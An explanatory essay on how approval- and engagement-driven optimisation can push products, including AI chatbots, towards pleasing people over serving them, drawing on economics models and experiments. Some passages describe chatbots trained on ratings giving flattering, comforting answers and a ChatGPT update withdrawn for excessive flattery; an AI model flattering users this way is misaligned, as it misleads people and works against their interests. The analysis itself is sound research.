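# Why companies may build AI that pleases people rather than serves them

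## The argument that companies supply the pleasant instead of the good

Companies that sell to the public choose between versions of a product largely by which one customers open more often, spend longer with, pay for or rate more highly. These responses reflect what people find pleasant or convenient at the time, but they are a poorer guide to how well people's lives go. Many writers have therefore argued that a company guided by such measures will drift towards products that please people even when those products leave them worse off. The argument applies to AI chatbots because developers train them partly on people's approval of individual answers.

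This worry appears as early as the fourth century BC, in Plato's *Gorgias* (translated 1925), where Socrates compares orators with cooks. He imagines a cook and a doctor competing before boys, or men as foolish as boys, over which of them understands wholesome food, and he thinks the doctor would starve to death. Socrates considers cookery a branch of flattery, which "aims at the pleasant and ignores the best".

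Later in the dialogue, Socrates expects that if anyone ever prosecutes him, he will be like a doctor accused by a cook before a jury of children. The cook reminds the children that the doctor cuts and burns them, starves them and makes them drink bitter things, while the cook has always given them plenty of nice food. The doctor's only true defence is that he did it all for their health, and the children would howl in protest.

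The children are right that the medicine was bitter, but wrong to judge its effect on their health by that experience. Socrates adds that the cook has a knack rather than an art, because he cannot explain the real nature of what he serves. He has learned what pleases people without learning what it does to their bodies. A company that tests hundreds of variations and keeps the popular ones can be in much the same position.

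### The argument in steps

The modern version runs as follows.

1. A company earns money from use, through sales, subscriptions or advertisements.
2. It compares versions of its product by what users do or say soon afterwards.
3. It keeps the version that scores higher.
4. Some features raise the score but lower welfare.
5. Over many rounds of comparison the product accumulates these features, whether or not anyone intended it.

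The usual tool for the second step is the A/B test. A company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product, then compares what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, the company can be fairly confident that the version caused any large difference in behaviour. But it learns only about the behaviour it recorded, and usually only over the days or weeks that the test ran.

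Training on approval applies the same logic inside an AI model. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe the common method in *Position*, a paper urging AI companies to offer a mode trained for long-term well-being. Raters compare candidate answers and mark the one they prefer, and training uses a score called a reward signal to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. This works well when a rater can judge success on the spot, as with code that either runs or doesn't, but less well for advice about someone's life. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous behaviour. On any one evening, it may be reasonable to answer that the other person is probably just busy. Repeated over weeks, that comforting answer can delay an honest look at the situation, and ratings of single answers would never penalise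 the delay.

A company can test a new page layout only after someone thinks of it, but training generates and scores huge numbers of answers without anyone designing each one. The result can surprise the developer. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much.

Step 4 is an empirical claim, and step 5 depends on how often it holds. Suppose a company tries many small changes, each with some effect on approval and some effect on welfare, both scattered around zero in a bell curve, and keeps every change that raises approval. If the two effects have a correlation of 0.5, a third of the changes it keeps will lower welfare, but the product will still improve on average. If the correlation is −0.5, two thirds will lower welfare and the product will get steadily worse. So a few harmful features don't establish the argument. It applies only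 to products where changes that raise approval tend to lower welfare, or to products so refined that the company has already made most of the changes that serve both. Anderson and colleagues accept a version of this limit. They regard immediate preference as a reasonable target for coding or summarising, but object to it for emotional support and guidance about life.

### Revealed preference and present bias

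A standard reason in economics to doubt step 4 is revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. On this view, if someone spends an hour on an app, the hour was worth more to them than the alternatives, and outsiders are badly placed to disagree.

The economist Robert Sugden explains the theory behind this in *Disengaging liberalism from rationality*. During the twentieth century, economists stopped trying to measure satisfaction directly and instead assumed that each person ranks outcomes in a stable and consistent way. From this and other assumptions, such as no market power and no hidden information, they could prove that a competitive market reaches a state in which nobody can do better by their own ranking without someone else doing worse. In *The New York Review of Books*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes two further defences: competition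 should drive out companies that deceive their customers, and the law can deal with fraud where competition fails.

The assumption also fits common sense. The economist Alex Tabarrok reviewed a book in which a co-author doubted that gourmet cat food tasted as good as its advertisements promised, and ate some to find out. Tabarrok suggested watching which food the cat was most eager to eat.

A problem arises when a person's ranking of options depends on when they choose. Present bias means giving extra weight to what happens now, so that one later regrets the choice. Suppose a pleasure is worth 10 to someone now but causes a harm of 14 tomorrow, perhaps in lost sleep, and they give anything later than the present only 0.6 of its full weight. In the moment, the pleasure counts in full and the harm counts as 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, so the total is 10 − 8.4 = 1.6 and the person accepts. If they decide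 a day ahead, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so the total is 0.6 × (10 − 14) = −2.4 and they refuse. With these weights, the reversal occurs for any harm between 10 and about 16.7, which is 10 divided by 0.6. Below that range the person accepts at either time, and above it they refuse at both.

A company's usage data would show only that the customer accepted. Suppose the company then tests a second version, which gives 13 now and takes away 18 tomorrow. In the moment, the customer values it at 13 − 10.8 = 2.2, more than the first version's 1.6, so an A/B test would favour it. Counted at full weight, it leaves the customer 5 worse off instead of 4. This is an example of step 5, and it requires no deception, since the customer may know both figures.

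### Measuring the wrong thing, or knowing and carrying on

Two different companies could end up selling that second version. One wants its customers to be happy and takes their use of the product as proof that they are. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) studies this kind of company. In its model, a platform whose only aim is its users' well-being can still make them worse off, much as a kind host can by refilling a bowl of potato chips because the guests keep eating. The platform goes wrong by inferring users' preferences from their behaviour, so removing the profit motive would not fix the problem.

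Some companies know their product is harmful and sell it anyway. Sunstein's review recounts an example from George Akerlof and Robert Shiller's book *Phishing for Phools*. By the late 1940s, scientists were finding an association between smoking and lung cancer, and the tobacco companies looked for other scientists who would insist that nobody had proved a link.

The distinction between honest error and knowing exploitation matters because the remedies differ. A company that has mistaken use for satisfaction can learn from asking its customers a week later whether they are glad they used the product. The tobacco companies had not made that mistake, so better surveys would hardly have changed what they sold. A single company can pass from error to exploitation when its researchers report a problem and its managers decide that fixing it would cost too much. Outsiders who see only the product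 often cannot tell which has happened.

### Does competition cure the problem or cause it?

Akerlof and Shiller, both Nobel laureates in economics, think that competition makes matters worse. In their 2015 book, "phishing" means getting people to act in the phisherman's interest rather than their own, and a "phool" is anyone on whom this works. Akerlof told the IMF (2015) that the idea went back to conversations about 25 years earlier with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman had remarked that psychology starts from human error, while economics starts from equilibrium, the principle that somebody will take any available profit. Together, these ideas imply that somebody will exploit any human weakness that is profitable to exploit.

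In an extract published in Naked Capitalism's *Angling for Dollars* (2015), the book compares investors to shoppers at supermarket checkouts. Shoppers look for the quickest lane, so no lane stays quick for long. Investors look for unusual profits in the same way, and if they see some in a customer's weakness, they go after them. The book's favourite example is Cinnabon, a chain that sells iced cinnamon rolls in airports and shopping malls, where the smell reaches tired people. The book argues that if Cinnabon hadn't done this, someone else would eventually have had a similar idea.

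Akerlof's account of the 2008 financial crisis describes something closer to flattery. Credit rating agencies had long built their reputations on accuracy. He told the IMF that as finance became more competitive, agencies that gave low ratings began to lose business, and ratings of mortgage securities drifted upwards while investors kept trusting them. In *Phools and Their Money*, the economist Arnold Kling disputes that this was deceit, pointing out that many of the banks that created these securities also kept them. If he is right, the episode fits honest error better than exploitation, but in both accounts raters faced the same pressure to please whoever brought them business.

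Kling's broader complaint is that the theory predicts more exploitation than we see. If sellers exploited every weakness, he argues, it would be prudent to buy nothing from anyone, but in most markets competition, norms and regulation leave mainly decent firms in business. He adds that most people walk past Cinnabon without stopping, and that Akerlof and Shiller give no way to predict which markets will go wrong. That last criticism of the book seems fair, though present bias suggests part of an answer. The danger should be greatest where the pleasure is immediate and the harm comes later, particularly if customers have trouble tracing the harm to the product. Sunstein similarly urges economists to name the particular bias at work and test for it.

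The economist Donald Boudreaux makes a sharper objection in *Does Cinnabon Prove We're Phools?* (2015), published by the free-market foundation FEE. He argues that if people really want protection from temptation, an entrepreneur can profit by selling it to them, and a market where that profit is still available is not in equilibrium. He half-jokingly proposes an "Odysseus Plan", whose members would owe $50 for every $5 they spent at Cinnabon. The person in the numerical example would sign up a day ahead but, once tempted, would pay up to 1.6 to get out of the contract. The plan therefore works only if the penalty is steep and nobody else can sell a way out.

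Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded attributes, consumer myopia, and information suppression in competitive markets*, give a more general reason why protecting customers may be unprofitable. Their example is a printer whose maker hides the high price of ink. Suppose printers cost 100 to make and most firms sell them for 80, recovering the loss from customers who don't think about ink. An honest firm charges 100, sells ink at cost, and advertises what its rivals are doing. A customer who sees the advertisement can then save the most by buying a rival's printer at 80 and finding cheap ink elsewhere, so the honest firm gains no sale. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing" and find that it can persist even in highly competitive markets where advertising costs nothing. Their result counters Boudreaux's claim that the prospect of profit must eventually attract a firm that protects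 customers. But it concerns customers who overlook hidden prices, and doesn't necessarily apply to someone who knows that a cinnamon roll is fattening and wants one anyway.

A critic at the Independent Institute, another free-market organisation, observes that many people accept lower returns to earn them ethically, so some phishing opportunities will go unused. That is surely true of individuals, but how much it protects customers depends on whether scrupulous sellers can survive competition from a less scrupulous one. Sunstein thinks they may well be at a disadvantage.

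Unlike all of these critics, Sugden defends the market, even though he accepts that people's preferences are inconsistent. He imagines himself as a tired traveller with a delayed connection who suddenly wants something sweet and finds a Cinnabon outlet in front of him. He may regret the roll later, but he wants it at that moment, and he values living under a system that lets people get what they want and will pay for, when they want it. He supports this view with a theorem that in a competitive equilibrium, any group of consumers can make any exchange among themselves that does not plainly lose one of them money compared with trading at market prices. The proof does not require anyone's wants to be consistent over time. The theorem shows that people have these opportunities but not whether using them makes their lives better, so someone who cares mainly about welfare can accept it and still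 worry about purchases people may regret.

### Who decides what is good for someone?

This argument assumes that someone can tell when a choice has left a person worse off. Plato could stipulate that the doctor was right. Akerlof and Shiller distinguish the wants that would really improve our lives from those of a "monkey on the shoulder". Anticipating the objection that this is presumptuous, they reply that they can see people making decisions that "NO ONE COULD POSSIBLY WANT". Tabarrok answers that people disagree, sometimes violently, about which decisions fit that description, and wonders whether indulging the monkey a little is part of a good life.

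Sugden's version of this paternalism objection is more careful. He agrees that nobody wants to be an alcoholic, but points out that nobody decides to become one. People decide on many separate occasions to have another drink, and each time they may really want it. He thinks *Nudge*, the book in which Richard Thaler and Sunstein propose steering people gently towards better choices, also moves too quickly from a bad outcome to the conclusion that people chose wrongly. Its stated aim is to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". But on diet it cites health statistics rather than people's own judgments, and these statistics can't settle whether a woman who picks a doughnut over a kiwi fruit one afternoon has made what she would call a mistake.

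The best reply is that a judgement about welfare can rest on the person's own reflective preference rather than on the taste of an official or a company. A reflective preference is what someone wants for themselves when they consider it calmly, before or after the choice. Kleinberg and colleagues take this view, treating the preferences of the patient, forward-looking self as the person's actual ones. Reflective preference is the least paternalistic standard available, and a company can apply it by asking people.

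The argument's weakness is that people may not have a calm and settled preference. Sugden cites a classroom experiment by Jack Knetsch, who gave one group coffee mugs and offered to swap them for chocolate bars; 89 per cent kept the mug. He gave a similar group the chocolate and offered the mug, and 90 per cent kept the chocolate. Psychologists can explain why people cling to what they already hold, but no experiment can establish which group was showing its true preference. Present bias is a somewhat easier case, because the person's judgement the day before agrees with their regret the day after, and both conflict with what they wanted when tempted. Someone must still decide that the two calm judgements count for more than that momentary want. People may also report regret because they feel they ought to.

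Measured outcomes avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers can follow people for weeks and record their sleep or progress towards a goal, or use an established questionnaire such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to collect this kind of evidence from users who volunteer it. They acknowledge that follow-up data are noisy, that only some people reply, and that collecting the data can turn into surveillance. The results may also depend on what researchers measure and when, because hard training or honest criticism can make someone feel worse this week but serve them well over a year.

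Some cases seem to call for an external standard, such as physical health, true belief, or the Aristotelian idea of flourishing. A person whose adviser has flattered them into a false belief about their own talent will endorse the adviser on calm reflection, and for a while may report being very satisfied with life. Only a standard that doesn't depend on their opinion can reveal the problem. The paternalism objection is also strongest here, since people who agree that lung cancer is bad may not agree about what makes a friendship good or how much comfort a grieving person should seek. Anderson and colleagues try to limit the problem by making their proposed mode optional, having the model briefly explain its disagreements, and letting users overrule it. They concede that some paternalism remains, because whoever sets the defaults and writes the labels still steers the user.

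## A model of a platform that mistakes time spent for satisfaction

Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips. The host may be right to refill it, but the guests may equally be hoping that someone will put the bowl out of reach. Refilling a bowl of salad would do no harm, but an empty bowl looks the same whether it held salad or chips.

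In the model, a well-meaning platform shows each user a stream of items, such as posts or videos. It can't observe users' welfare, so it measures engagement, defined as the number of items a user gets through in one session, and favors content that raises it. Each user has an impulsive self that reacts to the item on the screen and a considered self that thinks ahead. Utility means the user's welfare as the considered self judges it.

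### From two selves to two formulas

Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered self, while that self still wants to be there.
- W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to impulse, in which case the user goes on to the next one without stopping to think.

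Kleinberg and colleagues call q the "span" of the content and p its "moreishness", from a British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

A session then has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts until the considered self has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each item. It therefore lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, just as a die takes six rolls on average to show a six. Each item is worth v and takes time worth W, so the wanted part has an average net value of (v − W)/(1 − q).

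After that, further items are worth nothing to the considered self, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to impulse. The chance of at least one unwanted item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on. These chances add up to an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted items, each costing the user W. Adding the two parts together gives:

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

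Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The considered self also decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if expected utility is below zero.

Suppose v = 1.5 and W = 1. The table shows what happens as p and q change.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 5/6 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
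| Longer span | 0 | 14/15 | 15 | 7.5 |

Each unwanted item lowers the user's utility by exactly 1, so four cut it from 5 to 1 and a fifth cuts it to 0. If p rises above 5/6, the user quits. The version with the longer span also reaches 15 items, but it does this by holding the considered self's interest, and the user's utility ends up 50 per cent higher than at the start. An A/B test of either 15-item version against the original would show a 50 per cent rise in session length. Both measurements would be accurate, but the platform couldn't use them to tell the two versions apart. Policymakers face the same difficulty. The Hamilton Project (2026), a US economic policy group, describes distinguishing addictive features from merely engaging ones as a key challenge.

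### Why the longest sessions can be worth nothing

Suppose the platform can change only p. Raising p only adds unwanted items, so every increase makes sessions longer and the user worse off, and the best value for the user is zero. The platform can keep lengthening sessions by raising p until the user's utility reaches zero, because beyond that point the user stops visiting. So the value of p that maximises session length always leaves the user with zero utility, provided the content was worth visiting in the first place.

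The user's departure would puzzle anyone watching the platform's data, because engagement rises with each change until the user abruptly quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues remark that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. The result does not depend on who is optimising the feed. A well-meaning outsider who wrote a browser add-on to re-rank it would make the same mistake if the add-on used only the user's past behaviour.

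Content that appeals to impulse is often more enjoyable on reflection too, so Kleinberg and colleagues also consider a mixed case in which v rises with p. With W still at 1, q still at 0.9, and v = 1.5 + 0.4p, raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the session from 10 items to 11 and raises utility from 5 to 6, so engagement is a good guide up to that point. Beyond it, utility falls as sessions get longer. At p = 0.75 the session is 13 items long and utility is back to 5. Session length peaks at about 18.6 items, with p near 0.9, and by then utility is zero. The platform's chart of session length would climb throughout and would not show that the platform should have stopped at 11 items. Session length and utility rise together at first only if v increases fast enough with p. With these values of W and q, any slope below 0.1 in place of 0.4 would make the user worse off from the first increase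 in p.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content with the longest sessions differs from the content that is best for the user, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. The second case can occur without any lapse of self-control. Their plain-language summary gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial video. One clear video solves the problem in a few minutes, whereas a series of confusing ones keeps the person watching for much longer. In the model, if v falls from 1.5 to 1.2 while q rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the session doubles to 20 items and utility drops from 5 to 4, even with p at zero. A chatbot that spread a one-message answer over six messages would have the same effect.

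If no content is very moreish and every item is worth about the same, maximising session length comes close to maximising welfare. Engagement can therefore be a useful measure in this model, but a platform can't tell from session length alone whether those conditions hold.

### Evidence beyond session length

Platforms can supplement engagement data with surveys, but they collect far fewer survey answers than clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest using surveys to find out what kind of content a platform has, rather than to guide every decision. If changes that lengthen sessions also raise reported satisfaction, the platform can keep relying on engagement for that content, but if satisfaction falls, it should rely on engagement less.

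They also propose checking whether people report more satisfaction after long sessions than after short ones, but this check is easier to misread. They prove that, once sessions are long enough, satisfaction rises with length if q is greater than p and falls if p is greater than q. In the worked example with p = 0.8, q is still greater than p. A 30-item session leaves the user about 4.4 better off on average, and a 10-item session about 0.3 worse off. A survey would therefore make long sessions look better, even though moreish content has already removed four fifths of the benefit of visiting. Comparing satisfaction between versions of the product would reveal the loss.

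A platform could also ask users how long they meant to stay. The difference between that and the time they spent directly estimates the unwanted part of the session. Minimizing this difference is a poor goal, though, because someone who has given up on the platform has no unwanted use, and in the mixed case even the user's best outcome includes one unwanted item per session.

A platform can also learn from return visits, because the considered self decides whether to come back. Suppose a second user has better things to do, with a W of 1.2. This user stops visiting once sessions pass 12.5 items, while the original user stays until 15. A platform that looks only at people who still visit will see sessions getting longer, but if it also counts visitors, it will see that some have left.

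A platform can use design changes to test whether users are staying on impulse. A suggested break gives the considered self a chance to take over, so if many users leave straight after one, they were probably staying on impulse. Autoplay has the opposite effect, so if switching it on lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip much more than sessions of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Showing more recommendations makes it more likely that one will catch the impulsive self. If each thumbnail has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, five together have a 67 per cent chance. More choice also helps the considered self find something good, but the best number for the user is usually smaller than the number that maximises session length.

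*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) presents a related model of which items people choose, rather than how long they stay. Each item has an "enrichment" value and a "temptation" value, and people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose it. Suppose a documentary scores 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, and an action film scores 4 and 9. Someone who gives enrichment 40 per cent of the weight when choosing will pick the film, by 7 to 4.4. If they give it 70 per cent when rating, they will rate the documentary higher, by 6.2 to 5.5. A platform can estimate both values by comparing people's choices with their ratings.

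Recommending only worthy items doesn't solve the problem, because people may ignore them. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and then saw it on a 15-hour flight. Their system looks for items that are both enriching and tempting enough that the person will choose them over other activities. It outperformed simpler recommenders in simulations and on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. But the method assumes that people think more carefully when they rate something than when they choose it, which is plausible for a film they have sat through but less so for a thumbs-up given to a chatbot seconds after a flattering answer.

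### Users who misjudge themselves and content that adapts

Users' only protection in the model is that they quit when visiting stops being worthwhile, which requires them to foresee their own lapses. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that they do. If they don't, the result is worse. At p = 0.9, the worked example gives 19 items and a utility of −4, but a user who expects to stop after having had enough will anticipate a utility of 5 and keep coming back. The platform could then raise p almost to 1 without any warning in its engagement data.

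The assumption requires users to know only whether their visits are worthwhile overall, not to know p or q. Regular users have plenty of experience to judge this by. The assumption seems least plausible for new users, and for harms such as lost sleep that people may blame on something else.

Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the mix of content stays the same throughout a session because, they argue, a session uses up only a small part of what a platform offers. But a system that learned during the session could save its most moreish items for when the user was about to leave, which would lengthen only the unwanted part of the session. Learning could also raise v, if the system had some evidence of what the considered self values. The assumption fits a chatbot less well than a feed, since a chatbot composes each reply to fit the conversation so far. The model also leaves out habit,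 so today's use doesn't affect how strongly the user wants to return tomorrow.

The assumption that the user suddenly loses interest at the end of the wanted part matters less. In an alternative version, each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. The considered self then plans to leave earlier as p rises, so session length climbs, drops back a little and climbs again. Otherwise, the user behaves much the same.

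### Competition for attention

Kleinberg and colleagues leave out profit, but many platforms sell advertising, and unwanted items can carry advertisements too. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models free platforms that earn more the longer people use them. Each platform chooses how addictive to make its service, for example through infinite scrolling or intrusive notifications. In this model, making a service more addictive lowers the benefit of joining it but makes each further minute more attractive to someone who has joined. The consumer sees how addictive each service is, decides which ones to join, and then divides a limited amount of time among them.

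Competition pulls in two directions here. A consumer with several services to choose from loses little by refusing a bad one, and this restrains all of them. But each platform can also take time from its rivals by becoming more addictive. Which effect wins depends on how much time the consumer has to give. In the example that Ichihashi and Kim plot, spending time a on a service of addictiveness d is worth 1 − e^−(a − d), and each unit of time costs 0.5 in other things forgone. Working it through for two amounts of available time gives these results:

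| Time available | Platforms | Addictiveness | Consumer's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | One | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | Two | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1 | One | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1 | Two | 0.16 | 0.07 |

When the consumer has only 0.6 units of time available, they would spend all of it on a single service that wasn't addictive, so a monopolist gains nothing from addictive features. Two rivals do gain from them, because each wants a larger share of that time. When a full unit is available, the monopolist can draw out extra time, and it makes the service worse until the consumer is about to leave. Two rivals have to stop sooner, because the consumer could drop one and spend the time on the other.

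The finding for scarce time depends on an assumption about monopolists. A monopolist that already has all of the consumer's time earns the same whether its service is slightly addictive or not, and Ichihashi and Kim assume that it then chooses what is best for the consumer. If it chose what is worst, competition would help the consumer even when time was scarce. The assumption is unnecessary if addictive features cost something to build, because a monopolist then has a reason to avoid ones that earn it nothing. If they cost enough, rivals build more of them than the same platforms would under joint control, however much time people have, and the platforms would earn more if they all agreed to a limit.

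In this model, Akerlof and Shiller's claim that competition makes exploitation worse holds only if time is scarce and two other conditions are met. First, people must be able to divide their time among several services. If each person could join only one, rivals would compete to be the one they joined, and none would be addictive. Second, the addictive features must make the service worse. When a feature makes a service both better and more absorbing, competition produces more of it and consumers benefit.

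Consumers in Ichihashi and Kim's model, like those in Kleinberg's, foresee the harm. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a dominant platform and a smaller rival choose how much harmful but engaging content to show. Some users consider the harm when deciding which platform to join, and the rest do not. If few users foresee the harm, the dominant platform fills its feed with harmful content and keeps the users who don't foresee it. The others move to the rival, which offers them just enough to stay because they have no better option. Users are then exactly as well off as under a monopoly. If most users foresee the harm and the dominant platform has a strong advantage, competition helps users because that platform must show less harmful content to keep them. If the advantage is equally strong but the share of users who foresee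 the harm is between these extremes, competition can leave users worse off than a monopoly would, because the dominant platform gives up on most of the careful users and exploits the others. Banchio and colleagues add that generative AI could make these problems worse by making harmful but engaging content cheaper to produce and perhaps harder to recognise.

### Paying with money instead of time

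Ichihashi and Kim also consider platforms that charge a flat fee and earn nothing from the time people spend. Addictive features only reduce what people will pay to join, so every platform in the model chooses an addictiveness of zero. Ichihashi and Kim cite Netflix and YouTube Premium as examples of flat-fee services.

Customers aren't necessarily better off with paid services, because they have to pay the fee. In the same example, if the consumer has one unit of time and no other use for it, two paid services give 0.79 in enjoyment and charge 0.31 between them, leaving 0.48. Two free, addictive services leave 0.56. This is because, when services are addictive, time saved by dropping one is worth more on the other, so each platform has to offer a better deal to keep the consumer. Ichihashi and Kim prove that free services always leave the consumer better off than paid ones when there are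 at least two platforms and time has no other use. The last condition is a strong one, since people usually complain that these products crowd out sleep, work or other people.

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to subscriptions. In its model, some users think advertisements are more informative than they are. Welfare is lower when the platform relies on advertising, partly because it aims intense advertising at those users.

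In Ichihashi and Kim's model, the fee protects users because it is flat. A platform that charges by the episode still earns more when people watch more. *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the abstract of a study by Renjie Bao of Princeton University of a US short-drama platform where viewers top up their accounts. Bao used the top-ups viewers chose to infer how much they had planned to watch, and found that paying users watched 82.1 per cent more than they intended. He estimates that the temptation to continue lasts 11.2 minutes on average, while each episode lasts about one minute. In his simulations, selling the drama in larger units, setting default limits and adding breaks made viewers better off in the long run.

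## Social media: use that people say they regret

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how long they meant to stay and compare the answer with how long they stayed. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave people a way to hold themselves to their plans and recorded whether they used it.

### Paying people to use their phones less

The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and had them install an app that recorded what was on their phone's screen. The experiment ran from March to July 2020 and covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these. The researchers also asked them then about their smartphone use over the previous three weeks. 42 per cent said they had used their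 phones the right amount, 0.5 per cent said too little, and the rest, more than half, said too much. Those who said too much would ideally have cut their use by an average of 34 per cent.

The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants a bonus of $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. This works out at $2.50 for every hour given up. During those weeks, this group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than people without the bonus, a fall of 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues interpret this as habit formation, meaning that using an app today makes a person want to use it more later.

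They also gave a randomly chosen 60 per cent of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so nobody could loosen one on impulse, although most people could get some extra minutes, usually after a wait. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but in the final weeks 78 per cent still had limits that would have restricted their original use. The tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks, though about half of that time went to other apps on the phone.

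On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. This partly supports Boudreaux's claim that an entrepreneur could make money by selling protection from temptation. But before the experiment, only 5 per cent of the sample used any app to limit their phone use. Allcott and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that the existing tools may be too easy to evade, or that the time people waste may not be worth much to them.

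The experiment also tests an important assumption in Kleinberg's model, that users foresee their own lapses. Participants mostly did, and those with neither the bonus nor the limits underestimated their future use by only 6 minutes a day, about 4 per cent. Participants were worse at acting on what they foresaw. They correctly predicted that the bonus would have lasting effects, which gave them a reason to start cutting down before it began, but they barely did so.

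### Where the 31 per cent comes from

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of the time people spend on these apps. That is about twice the reduction they observed when they gave people limits, because the estimate combines both halves of the experiment in a model:

1. They assume that the limits removed all temptation. The fall in use over the first three weeks, 24 minutes a day, is then temptation's direct effect.
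2. The bonus shows how much of a reduction lasts. About a third of it (19 minutes out of 56) carried over into the next three weeks, and about a fifth (12 out of 56) into the three weeks after that. If it keeps fading at that rate, each minute removed now takes nearly another minute off later use.
3. Someone who was permanently free of temptation would therefore end up using the apps about 48 minutes a day less, and 48 is 31 per cent of 153.

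The assumption in step 1 is cautious, since people who can extend a limit presumably still feel some temptation. The assumption in step 2 has weaker support. If old habits faded as they do in the model, the limits should have had more effect over time, but their effect fell to 19 minutes a day by the last week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people may have lost motivation, or that habits respond differently to limits and to money. People achieved the 16 per cent reduction with the tool, but the 31 per cent figure is a projection.

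Both figures come from volunteers during the first months of the pandemic, when 88 per cent of them said they were using their phones more than before. The surveys also walked people through setting their limits, and Allcott and colleagues expect the tool would have had a smaller effect without this help.

The main standard of welfare here is the plan a person made in advance, and by that standard the loss to each user is fairly small. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, so in proportion a 24-minute cut corresponds to about $1.09 an hour, which measures how much temptation adds to the apps' appeal. The minutes a person would almost have planned to spend anyway cost them next to nothing, and the least wanted ones cost them the full $1.09 an hour, so the average loss is half of that. For 24 minutes a day, that is 22 cents, or about $80 a year. Across 240 million American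 users, Allcott and colleagues put the total at about $19 billion a year, compared with Facebook's worldwide profit of $29 billion in 2020. They caution that they don't know how the effects would build up over a longer period. After a year of lighter use, a person might have more peace of mind, or might miss their friends.

Participants' reports of how they felt support the same conclusion, but only weakly. Those given the bonus or the limits were less likely to say that they lost sleep to their phones or used them mindlessly. The bonus raised scores on a seven-question index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations (one standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the average). Better concentration accounted for much of the gain. The researchers couldn't detect any change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression, and the effect of the limits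 on the whole index was too small to distinguish from zero.

### What Twitter's feed showed and what users wanted to see

Allcott and colleagues measured how long people spent on the apps, not what they saw there. A feed could also fail its users by showing them posts they would rather not see during the time they planned to spend. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for this on Twitter, which became X later that year. Twitter's main feed ranked posts by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. Users could switch to a chronological feed, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed. The company had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on Twitter with the ranked feed.

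In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten posts from each person's ranked and chronological feeds, using a browser extension that hid the posts while it copied them. Participants then answered questions about every post, with the two feeds mixed in random order. The table shows the ranked feed's average minus the chronological feed's, in standard deviations.

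| Participants' answers | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author's hostility to the other political side | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the posts in the ranked feed overall, so engagement was of some use as a guide to what they wanted, but it failed for politics. The political posts in the ranked feed were much angrier than the ones participants would have seen in chronological order, and participants said they wanted them less. The ranked posts also left readers feeling worse about the other political side.

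Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, since platforms test their feeds partly on whether users come back. Instead, readers felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey. A company watching for people to leave might therefore not notice a problem, because the feed that annoyed people about politics also made them happier.

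This study measures welfare by stated preference, meaning whether someone wants to see more posts like the one in front of them. That is more reflective than a click, but it covers one post at a time and doesn't show whether a person's life goes better. Someone might prefer to avoid distressing news but be glad a month later to have read it.

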